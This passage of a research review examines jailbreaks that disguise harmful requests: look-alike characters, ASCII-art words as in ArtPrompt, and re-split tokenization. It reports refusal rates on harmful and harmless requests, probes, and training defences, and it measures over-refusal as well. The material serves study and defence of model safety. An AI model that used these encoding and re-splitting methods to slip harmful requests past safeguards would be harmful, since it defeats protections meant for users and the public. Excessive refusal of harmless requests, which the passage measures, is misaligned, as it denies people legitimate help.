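Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Mistral-7B, and Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data and methods. The requests came from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues warn that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so a model may reasonably refuse a few of them.

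Each model received all 200 requests in three conditions:

- **Plain:** the request in ordinary English.
- **Template:** the same ordinary English after a sentence announcing that the request is encoded.
- **Encoded:** the request in look-alike characters after the same announcement.

The researchers measured refusals and did not report attack success rates. A judge of the kind used to detect successful jailbreaks had flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless plain requests, which contained no attack.

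The table gives the share of requests refused in the plain and encoded conditions.

| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: encoded | Harmless: plain | Harmless: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
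| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The four models' refusal rates on encoded harmful requests differ by at most 0.08, compared with 0.57 for harmful requests in plain English. In simulations, the refusal rates of four identical models answering 100 encoded requests typically differed by 0.04 by chance, so a difference of 0.08 is of little use for ranking the four models.

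The difference between the models shows up in the harmless requests. For Llama, the harm gap is 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 in plain English and 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00 in look-alike characters. For Qwen, the figures are 0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81 and 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. Llama lost its whole harm gap and Qwen lost about a quarter, yet a benchmark of only harmful requests would rate Llama slightly safer.

Such a benchmark would be even more misleading about Mistral. Its refusal rate rose from 0.38 to 0.91 on harmful requests, which would look like a large improvement in safety, but it also rose from 0.01 to 0.63 on harmless ones. Its harm gap shrank by 0.09, which is too small a loss to distinguish from chance, unlike the losses for the other three models.

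Because all four models refused nearly every encoded harmful request, the experiment can't show whether the format makes the models behave alike or just pushes all their refusal rates close to the maximum. A finer measure than whether a model refused might still reveal differences between them.

### How rare the harmless control is

Wei and colleagues had included a harmless control in 2023, but it was only one question. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, along with two benchmarks of excessive refusal, and recorded whether each measured refusals of harmless requests in the transformed format. Only *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did. Handa and colleagues reworded 50 harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping the alarming words, so that a question about poisoning someone's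 food became one about neutralizing a poison. They encoded these requests in five ciphers and counted how many the models wrongly treated as unsafe. According to Zhang and colleagues, who read a later version of the study, the rate reached 40% for one model. Handa and colleagues did not compare these results with a plain English baseline, so they don't show how much the ciphers changed the harm gap.

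Counting only refusals of harmful requests can mislead even when the requests aren't encoded. In *RefusalBench*, which tests refusals of biology research requests, nine models each refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for harmless ones range from 3% to 91%.

### The template or the characters

Studies of encoded attacks usually attribute the whole difference between plain and encoded requests to the encoding, even though the encoded version normally adds a template as well. Zhang and colleagues' template condition separates the two effects by adding the template while keeping the request in ordinary English. Any drop in the harm gap between the plain and template conditions is therefore due to the template's announcement, and any further drop in the encoded condition is due to the characters.

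The researchers ran all three conditions again for this comparison, so the harm gaps below differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain | Template | Encoded | Lost to the template | Lost to the characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

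Adding a template sentence that described the requests as encoded removed four-fifths of Llama's harm gap, even with no characters changed. Llama refused 10% of harmless requests in plain English and 83% of the same requests with that sentence added. The sentence had little effect on Qwen, and nearly all of Qwen's loss came from changing the characters. Tülu 3 was closer to Llama, and changing the characters had no clear effect beyond that of the template. The template may even have widened Mistral's gap, though that change is within the range of chance.

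Researchers who tested only Llama, without a template condition, would blame look-alike characters for an effect that came mostly from one sentence in the template. The same mistake is possible with any encoded attack that includes an explanation of the code. In Yuan and colleagues' CipherChat experiments, describing plain English as a cipher, together with harmful examples, made GPT-4 far less likely to refuse. Here a similar description, without examples, made Llama refuse almost everything. The wording can raise or lower refusals, so researchers have to measure its effect for each model and template.

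The experiment lacks a fourth condition with look-alike characters and no announcement, and the characters might have a larger or smaller effect when nothing warns the model about them. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested something close to this by sending five small open models 300 harmful requests in look-alike characters, followed only by an emoji. Llama-3.1-8B handled about 96% of them safely. Maddula acknowledges that the study didn't include harmless requests, so this result could reflect good judgement or a tendency to refuse everything.

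### Whether the models could read the text

A model that can't read its input could also have a harm gap of zero, so Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode each request and restate it. The four models did so for 88% to 98% of the harmful requests in look-alike characters. For Llama, Qwen and Mistral, the success rates on harmful and harmless requests differed by at most two percentage points. Tülu 3 decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones. That difference may have added a few refusals of harmless requests, which would make its encoded harm gap look smaller than it is.

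The researchers also tried two encodings that none of the models could decode, and the models refused nearly 100% of both the harmful and the harmless requests. Llama's refusals of look-alike text followed the same pattern, so refusal rates alone could not have shown that Llama could read it. The decoding test shows that it could, which rules out the simplest form of the reading explanation, that Llama treated harmful and harmless requests alike because it could not tell what they said.

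However, the test measures whether a model can read the text when asked to, and Llama might still fail to read it while answering a request. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the template condition Llama refused 83% of harmless requests written in ordinary English. Llama seems to have reacted more to the claim that the text was encoded than to what the text asked for. Qwen's loss came from the characters, so it may still have partly failed to read them while answering.

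Maddula's results offer some evidence about whether models understand look-alike text when they respond to requests, because the study counted misunderstandings separately from safe replies. Across the five models, 6% of replies to look-alike requests showed a misunderstanding, compared with 66% of replies to Base64 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the look-alike figure was only 1%. One model answered a Base64 request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce. The models gave harmful answers to 343 requests in plain English, and they misunderstood 299 of those requests in Base64. A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would have recorded this as a large gain in safety. These rates probably overstate misunderstanding in Base64, since a human checker sometimes judged a reply safe when the automated judge had marked it as a misunderstanding. They may also understate misunderstanding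 of look-alike text, because Maddula counted every short refusal as safe, whether or not the model had understood the request.

### Echoed text counted as refusal

Small models often respond to encoded text by repeating it. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge, a language model, to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When they gave the judge 1,500 encoded requests as if they were replies, it classified every one as a refusal, so a model that just copies its input would appear perfectly safe.

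To limit the problem, the researchers recalculated each harm gap without the echoed replies and discarded results that changed too much. Look-alike characters passed this check on all four models. For Llama, removing the echoes changed the harm gap by only 0.002. Two other formats, extra-wide letters and inserted invisible characters, failed on three of the four models.

The check does not remove irrelevant replies. Two other language models relabelled a sample of 200 replies, and their labels imply that between 49% and 63% of what the judge called refusals were echoes or irrelevant text. Llama's 0.99 on harmless requests therefore means that it almost never gave a useful answer, though some of those replies may not have been refusals in the ordinary sense. The harm gap of zero still means that Llama failed to help with harmless requests as often as it avoided helping with harmful ones.

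### A second encoding with a different result

Only one other format of the seven that Zhang and colleagues screened passed both the decoding and echo checks on more than one model. It uses the bold letters that Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, provides for mathematics. Three of the models decoded it perfectly.

| Model | Harmful: refused | Harmless: refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
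| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B (cannot decode it) | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Qwen kept almost all of its harm gap here. Llama kept some of its gap, so its total loss on look-alike text does not extend to all encodings.

Tülu 3 is the most informative case for comparing the two explanations. Its harm gaps in the two formats are similar, 0.38 for bold letters and 0.45 for look-alikes, but they shrank for opposite reasons. With look-alike characters, it still refused 93% of harmful requests but also about half of the harmless ones. With bold letters, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 44%, and it refused even fewer harmless requests than in plain English. The model could read the bold letters and answered harmless requests in them, but it stopped refusing more than half of the harmful ones, as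 the missing-training explanation predicts. The judge's broad definition of refusal strengthens this evidence, because a reply had to engage with the request to avoid being counted as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues did not grade how harmful those answers were.

The same model can become too cautious in one unfamiliar format and too permissive in another. The harm gap alone doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers need to report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

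### More safety training in ordinary English

Llama and Tülu 3 start from the same pretrained model, so the difference in their behaviour on look-alike text must come from later training. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each of its three training stages, which let Zhang and colleagues track the harm gap from stage to stage.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a model that first learned from about 939,000 example conversations. About 111,000 of the prompts were for safety and declining requests. These included harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which were meant to discourage excessive refusal. The next stage trained the model to prefer the better of two replies and reused some of the safety prompts. The last stage rewarded it for solving mathematics problems correctly and following precise instructions, and used no safety prompts.

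| | After examples | After preference pairs | After rewarded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall (plain minus encoded) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

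From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose by 0.25 in plain English and by 0.26 in look-alike characters, so the shortfall between them was about a third at both stages. Both gains came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. A benchmark containing only encoded harmful requests would not have shown the improvement, because the refusal rate for those went from 0.99 to 0.94, a change small enough to be chance.

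Zhang and colleagues initially misread these results. They saw the model refuse fewer encoded harmless requests at each stage and concluded that training was gradually repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew this conclusion after measuring the plain condition, which showed that the model was becoming less likely to refuse harmless requests in any format.

For developers, this suggests that general training improves behaviour on look-alike text but won't make it as good as behaviour on plain English. The improvement also counts against a strict version of the missing-training explanation, in which safety behaviour stays confined to the formats that safety training covered. The encoded harm gap grew most, from 0.29 to 0.46, in the last stage, which trained the model on mathematics and instruction following. Perhaps a model that follows instructions better is less affected by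 a request's unusual appearance, but the researchers tested only the change over the whole training process, and one model's history can't establish the cause.

Closing the remaining shortfall would probably require training the model on look-alike text itself, with both harmful and harmless examples so that it doesn't refuse everything in that format, as Llama does.

### A withdrawn probe and an open question

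These refusal rates don't show whether Llama still detects harm in look-alike text but doesn't refuse, or no longer detects it. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out by training a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain English. They then applied it to encoded versions of the same requests, where it worked almost perfectly on all four models.

The result was misleading because the probe had been trained on all of those requests. When a model can decode a request, its activation for the encoded version is close to its activation for the plain one, so the probe could succeed by matching individual requests without detecting harm. When the researchers tested the probe on requests it had not been trained on, its scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored higher on unfamiliar requests in plain English. The drop may mean that look-alike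 text weakens the harm signal, but the researchers considered 100 requests of each kind too little evidence and withdrew the analysis.

The refusal results also rest on those 200 requests, which the researchers used both to choose their cut-offs and to measure the outcomes. The researchers make no claim about larger models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current frontier models refuse 3% to 10% of the same harmless requests in plain English, which is similar to the 1% to 16% for the four small models. Researchers would have to test each model separately to find out how far those rates rise when the requests are in look-alike characters.

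## Words drawn in ASCII art

ASCII art is pictures made from ordinary keyboard characters. A single row of asterisks and spaces means nothing, but stacked rows can show the word BOMB in large letters, which a person reads at a glance. A language model receives the rows as a single sequence of tokens, so two marks one above the other on a screen may be far apart in the model's input.

The best-known claim that poor reading causes a jailbreak comes from *ArtPrompt* (2024), in which Jiang, Xu and colleagues took the words in a harmful request that were most likely to trigger a refusal and replaced them with ASCII art of the same words. They attribute the attack's success to the models' poor recognition of ASCII art. They also blame safety training that treats text only as words with meanings, which is closer to the missing-training explanation. Their main experiments don't separate the two explanations.

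### How well models could read drawn letters

To measure how well models read ASCII art, Jiang and colleagues built the Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC), a benchmark of 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts and 8,000 sequences of two to four characters. GPT-4 did best on both parts, getting 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences exactly right. Guessing would score about 6% on single characters, because the prompt told the model whether to expect a letter or a digit. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 scored between 11% and 14% on single characters, not far above guessing.

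These scores probably understate how well the models could read the attack prompts. For the attack, the researchers chose fonts that all the models read comparatively well, and they added instructions for working out the word. An English word in a sentence is also easier to guess than an arbitrary string. In the one full example they published, GPT-4 correctly spelled out an eleven-letter word before answering the request. They did not report how often the models identified the drawn words during the attack, which is the most important figure for assessing their explanation.

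### What the attack achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and only a 5 counted as a success. The average success rate was 52% when the researchers could use several fonts and 36% with a single font. The same requests in plain English succeeded 1% of the time.

| Model | Single characters read | Not refused, one font | Success, one font | Success, several fonts |
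|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 90 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 78 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude 2 | 11 | 34 | 20 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 13 | 98 | 60 | 76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 66 | 14 | 20 |

Across these five models, the ability to read ASCII art doesn't predict how often the attack succeeds. GPT-4 was the best reader and Llama 2 the worst, yet the single-font attack had about the same low success rate on both. Claude 2 and Gemini Pro read about equally well, but the attack succeeded three times as often on Gemini. The models' safety training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading ability.

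Llama 2 failed to refuse 66% of the requests but gave an extremely harmful answer to only 14%. Many of its replies must have been neither refusals nor extremely harmful, as one would expect from a model that could hardly read the letters. The refusal counts are rough, however, because the researchers searched for stock refusal phrases, a method that Souly and colleagues found unreliable. For another attack in the same comparison, the phrase search counted only 30% of GPT-3.5's replies as non-refusals, although 54% received the highest harm score.

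### Teaching a model to read the drawings

One of the paper's smaller experiments tests the reading explanation almost directly. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single characters, which contain nothing harmful, and tested it on the other 40%. Its accuracy rose from 10.26% to 71.54%, but the share of replies to the attack with the highest harm score fell only from 72% to 64%. With 50 requests, that is four replies, which could easily be chance. If poor reading had been the main reason the model didn't refuse, the attack should have failed much more often after the fine-tuning.

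Those replies moved to lower scores. The share scoring 4 rose from 8% to 10%, and the share scoring 2 rose from 6% to 12%. The combined share scoring 1 or 3 was 14% both before and after the training. A plain refusal should score 1, so at most seven of the 50 replies were refusals even after the model had learned to read the letters.

Jiang and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that this kind of training could reduce the weakness. The result better supports the missing-training explanation, because GPT-3.5 became far better at reading the format but its refusals hardly extended to harmful requests that used it.

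The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the model practised on single characters, while the attack used whole words. If it read each letter correctly 71.54% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read every letter correctly in 26% of four-letter words and 7% of eight-letter words. It may have done better in the easier fonts used for the attack, but the researchers did not report how well it read words after the training. Second, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found in 2023. The fine-tuning could therefore have offset any increase in refusals from better reading. Testing the fine-tuned model on harmful requests in plain English would have shown whether its refusals had weakened.

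### Making the drawings harder to read

Jiang and colleagues also changed the drawings in ways that should make them harder to read. When they arranged the letters vertically, the average success rate of the single-font attack fell from 36% to 20%. They conjecture that the vertical arrangement made the word harder to recognise, but they did not measure this. They had tested a set of fonts and found that all the models read them poorly, and with those fonts the average fell from 36% to 24%. Much of both drops came from GPT-3.5, whose rate fell from 72% to 24% with vertical letters and to 36% with the difficult fonts.

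The attack worked less well when the drawings were harder to read. If it worked simply because models read ASCII art badly, harder drawings should have made it work better. The drop is consistent with the missing-training explanation, since a model can't give a harmful answer about a word it has neither read nor guessed.

The share of replies without a refusal phrase also fell from 73% to 54% with vertical letters. The models may have become more cautious about text they couldn't read, or they may have apologised for being unable to identify the word, which the phrase search could have counted as a refusal.

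### Enough to answer, too little to refuse

The reading explanation can accommodate these results if a harmful answer requires partial reading, in which the model picks up enough of the word to answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. The attack would then work best on models that read ASCII art moderately well. Models that read it less well couldn't tell what the user wanted, and models that read it better would recognise the harm and refuse.

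Both explanations predict that models that read ASCII art very poorly will fail to refuse, so the evidence that separates them must come from models that read it better. The ArtPrompt experiments offer little sign that better reading restores refusals, apart from the four-reply difference in GPT-3.5. In *ArtPerception*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that drawn words still worked against some commercial models in 2025. They also found that a small Llama model gave more harmful answers to the versions it read better, with no clear change in how often it refused.

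The published GPT-4 example is also hard to explain by partial reading, because the model wrote out the whole word in plain English and then gave the harmful instructions. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 tests, by contrast, GPT-4 usually refused when it could reply in plain English. But the ASCII art case is a single example chosen for publication, and the model identified the word only after it had started to comply, perhaps too late to refuse.

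A better test would record how much of the drawn word the model identified in each request, then compare refusal rates for words it read fully, partly and not at all. If partial reading is the cause, the words it read fully should produce the most refusals. Probes could show whether the harm signal is present before the model starts to write.

### What a blank would show

Jiang and colleagues point out that a model may infer the drawn word from the rest of the sentence. In their example, the user asks how to make and distribute a certain kind of money, and few words other than "counterfeit" would fit. If models mostly guess the word, the drawing itself contributes little, and the attack works because it removes the word that would have triggered a refusal.

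The paper lacks an obvious control, a prompt with the word left blank. If the blank worked as well as the drawing, the attack would have little to do with reading ASCII art, whereas vague or off-topic replies would mean that the models get something from the drawing. An appendix varies the number of hidden words but still draws each one. Hiding two words instead of one lowered the average success rate only from 36% to 32%. The success rate rose for GPT-4 and Claude, an increase Jiang and colleagues attribute to stronger reasoning, and fell for the other three models.

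A test of defences gives a rough idea of what might happen if a blank replaced the drawn word. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before the target model received it, which Jiang and colleagues think may break up the drawing. The attack's average success rate fell from 36% to 17%. On Claude it fell from 20% to zero, so the attack may have depended on the drawing there. On GPT-4 it barely changed, from 16% to 18%, perhaps because GPT-4 guessed the word from context. But the researchers did not report what the paraphrases contained, and GPT-3.5 may have kept or spelled out some of the drawn words.

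The paper also doesn't test harmless requests with drawn words. Claude refused about two-thirds of the harmful ones, but it may tend to refuse any prompt containing a block of strange characters.

Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to refuse harmful requests containing drawn words. They suggest including ASCII art in both pretraining and safety training, but leave this to future work. An experiment that did so would have to test the model on fonts left out of the training, because Peng and colleagues found that refusals learned on one letter code hardly transferred to others.

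### Reading in 2025 and 2026

More recent models recognise many ASCII pictures but still have trouble with drawn letters. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 3,526 pictures of things such as animals and furniture, with four descriptions to choose from for each. Guessing would score 25%, and people averaged 98.33%. In the updated results, GPT-5 scored 55.90% when it received the pictures as text and 87.81% when it received them as images. GPT-4o scored 43.40% with text and 82.62% with images.

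The scores depend heavily on the choice of pictures and wrong answers. On a similar four-choice test in *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o identified about 75% of the pictures from text alone, while the newer but smaller GPT-5-mini scored 62% and GPT-3.5 scored 39%. Jia and colleagues drew their wrong answers from related concepts, which may be one reason their test is harder.

Drawn letters are a closer match to the attack. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested models on random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits drawn in more than 50 fonts. When the drawings were supplied as text, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not read a single string correctly. Gemini came closest, with an average similarity of 39.38% between its answers and the correct strings, compared with 12.50% for GPT-5.2. When the drawings were supplied as images, Gemini's similarity rose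 to 55.48%, but it still got almost no strings entirely right. The study did not measure how well people could read the same drawings.

A model can score zero on whole strings even if it reads most characters correctly. At 70% accuracy per character, it would get all of an 11-character string right only about 2% of the time. The strings were also random, so spelling and context couldn't help, and the prompt asked for the answer alone. Working through the problem doesn't always help, though. Chong also gave one simple drawing to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, and both failed. Gemini took over 145 seconds and got one character right.

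Chong suspects that tokenization is part of the problem, as do Jia and colleagues. A tokenizer merges neighbouring characters within a row, and where it splits the row depends on the other characters there, so a vertical line can fall inside a different token on every row. Jia and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on ASCII pictures with the correct answers did not improve its score. Adding written explanations of how the parts of each picture fit together raised the score from 28% to 36%. They suspect that the model learned to recognise fragments and combine them, but did not get better at recognising the whole shape.

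A model may also overlook a drawn word if nobody tells it the word is there. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*, showed eight models images of offensive words drawn in characters and asked about each image's emotional tone. The models labelled 45% of the images negative when the letters were made of solid blocks, but only 6% when they were made of cheerful English words. The models seem to have read the small words and missed the large word they formed. Every image contained an offensive word, so the experiment can't show how often the models would label harmless drawings negative. A model could also have read a word correctly and not considered it negative.

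The newest models in these tests date from around the end of 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so those of late 2026 can probably read drawn words better than the tested models could, especially a single English word that the rest of the sentence makes easy to guess. With ASCII art, unlike Base64, a model could still plausibly fail to refuse because it misread the request, so studies should report attack success rates alongside a reading test on the same words.

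## The same text split into different tokens

Codes, look-alike characters and ASCII art change the characters in a request, so it is always possible that the model misread it. A tester can also keep every character the same and change only how the text is split into tokens.

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains single letters as well as shorter and longer pieces of text, so the same string can usually be split in many ways. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) introduces the problem with the word "penguin". The Llama 3 tokenizer always splits it into [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] spells the same word and also consists of tokens from its vocabulary. A seven-letter word has up to 2⁶ = 64 possible splits, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Developers train models almost entirely on the split the tokenizer produces, called the canonical tokenization.

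Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, call re-splitting an unusually clean way to perturb a prompt, because it leaves every byte of the text unchanged. The tester also doesn't need to explain a code or ask for an unusual kind of reply. If a model refuses a request in one split and answers it in another, the wording can't explain the difference.

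Someone typing into a chat window can't choose the tokens. The attack needs a model whose weights are public or a service that accepts token numbers, and as Geh and colleagues note, a company can block it by accepting only text. Re-splitting is therefore more useful as an experiment than as an attack.

### How well models read unusual splits

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks of ordinary tasks, with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 73.1%. When the researchers split the text into single characters, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

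These averages overstate how much the weaker readers understood, because a model that understood nothing would still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. On one set of easy science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4%. OLMo's reading losses matter below because researchers have since studied refusals most closely in that model.

Zheng and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat single words split into unusual tokens, and it got 92.0% right. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, it identified the misspelled one only 55.8% of the time, close to guessing. The model recovers the re-split word but seems to treat it as misspelled. The version of Llama without chat training repeated 90.8% of the words correctly, yet wrote garbled text when answering a prompt split into characters. A garbled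 reply is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to read its input.

Repeating a word tests whether a model can read it when asked. The best evidence that models also read split words while doing another task comes from *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models questions split into single characters and found that the activations came to represent the whole words. When they removed these representations from the early layers onwards, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Removing them only from the late layers made little difference. So the models rebuilt the words early on and relied on them to answer, without being told to decode the text.

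Models read text less reliably outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. When text was split into tokens at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its usual performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose text the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

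### Refusals under unusual splits

Geh and colleagues tested small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. On harmless questions, accuracy declined gradually as the split moved further from the canonical one. To test refusals, they wrote a program to search for splits of a harmful request that make a compliant reply more likely. They scored the replies with Souly and colleagues' method, which gives nonsense the same score as a refusal.

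On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo. These scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, but they would have stayed near zero if the models had stopped understanding the requests. For one request about malware, the researchers also tried random splits at every distance. Llama's score rose with distance and then fell, perhaps because the model lost too much of the meaning to give a useful answer.

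Geh and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining is so large that the model learns to link a text's meaning to many of its splits, including ones it never encounters. Safety training is comparatively small and centred on canonical tokens, so it may not generalize to as many splits. This would be a very pure case of mismatched generalization, but their experiments don't test the explanation directly.

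### How unevenly splits disturb a model

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, went further, starting with the effect of a single cut. They took 20 harmless sentences, split one token at a time in each of 526 possible places, and measured how well the base version of OLMo-2-7B predicted a fixed continuation. Their measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation:

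f(t) = −log P(continuation | t)

Here t is the sequence of tokens, and a higher f means a worse prediction. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The median split raised f by only 0.11 nats, which lowers the continuation's probability by about 10%, and 39.2% of splits improved the prediction. The most harmful split, which cut "river" into "riv" and "er", raised f by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that made the prediction worse, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total damage.

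The researchers then added up to 20 splits to each of 16 sentences in random order. The number of splits alone accounted for 36% of the variation in damage, differences between sentences for another 43%, and the choice of tokens to split for the remaining 21%. An average reading score can therefore combine requests that a model reads perfectly well with others that it barely reads, so a study should ideally test reading on the same requests it uses to measure refusals.

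### A refusal probe and a topic probe

To find out what the attack disturbs inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B, using prompts in canonical tokens. The "refusal probe" separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the topic probe sorts harmful prompts into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. The researchers then applied both probes, unchanged, to 63 harmful prompts in three conditions. In one condition, they split the prompts at random into as many tokens as the attack had used.

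| Tokens | Refusal probe: share labelled harmful | Topic probe: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random splits of the same depth | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Splits found by the attack | 0.317 | 0.587 |

The refusal probe missed harm on 18 more prompts under the attack than under random splits, while the topic probe classified one more prompt correctly. The attack seems to have weakened whatever the refusal probe detects without making the subject of the request any harder to read than random splitting does.

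But the model may not have read the requests normally. Always guessing the most common topic would score 0.35, so random splitting removed about half of the topic probe's advantage over guessing.

The search also favours this pattern because it looks for splits that produce a compliant answer, which a model can't give unless it still understands the request. With an earlier version of the attack, the researchers ran a second search aimed at the topic probe, and it hid the topic on 36 of the 49 prompts that the probe had classified correctly. The topic signal is therefore fragile too, and it survives the search for compliant answers because that search depends on the model understanding the request. Random splits avoid this bias but still cause failures. With 21 to 40 extra tokens, they led to an unsafe reply in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 40.0% for splits found by the search for compliant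 answers and none for canonical tokens.

Wolf and colleagues next tested whether the model could still refuse. They took the 80 re-split requests that it had answered unsafely and added a refusal direction, computed from prompts in canonical tokens, to its activations. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and unsafe replies fell to 5.0%. A random direction of the same length left 92.5% of the replies unsafe. The later steps that turn a refusal signal into a refusal evidently still work, but the re-split requests don't trigger them. At the same strength, however, the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts, so it didn't restore the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse.

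### Training a model to ignore the split

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, had shown that training on random splits makes a model's answers to ordinary tasks more stable, but they did not test refusals. The consistency training that Wolf and colleagues introduced teaches a model to respond to a re-split prompt as it already responds to the canonical one. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, give it the prompt in canonical tokens, and record a reply y. They then give the model in training a re-split version of the same prompt and penalise any difference in its predictions along that reply:

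D = Σⱼ KL( P_frozen(· | canonical prompt, y up to j) ‖ P_trained(· | re-split prompt, y up to j) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The researchers drew eight random splits for each prompt. On average, these made the prompt 3.62 times as long in tokens. The main training run used 4,053 harmless prompts and 1,547 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts drawn from a pool of 320 requests. The researchers didn't need to write new refusals because the original model already refused these requests in canonical tokens.

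They re-split only the prompt, never the reply, and they prove why this matters. Let Z be the text of the prompt, X the text of the reply, and t a random split of Z. The split depends on nothing except Z, so it carries no extra information about the reply, and P(X | t) = P(X | Z). If the reply keeps its canonical tokens, the average loss is

loss = H(X | Z) + a term that is never negative

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the reply that remains once the prompt is known. The second term is zero when the model gives every reply its true probability, however the prompt is split. The lowest possible loss is therefore H(X | Z), as in ordinary training, and a model that is perfect on canonical prompts can reach it by treating other splits the same way.

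Splitting the reply at random would raise that minimum, because the model would also have to predict the random choice of split. For example, if every reply had four equally likely splits, the minimum loss would be H(X | Z) + log 4, an increase of 1.39 nats. The model would also learn to write non-canonical tokens. Models trained with heavily re-split replies produced between 42% and 92% non-canonical tokens, compared with under 0.1% when only the prompts were re-split in training.

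The proof applies to an ideal model with unlimited data. In practice, training somewhat reduced the accuracy of all three models. The table shows the attack's success rate on 200 new harmful requests and scores on three benchmarks, before and after training. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K school mathematics, and IFEval the ability to follow precise instructions.

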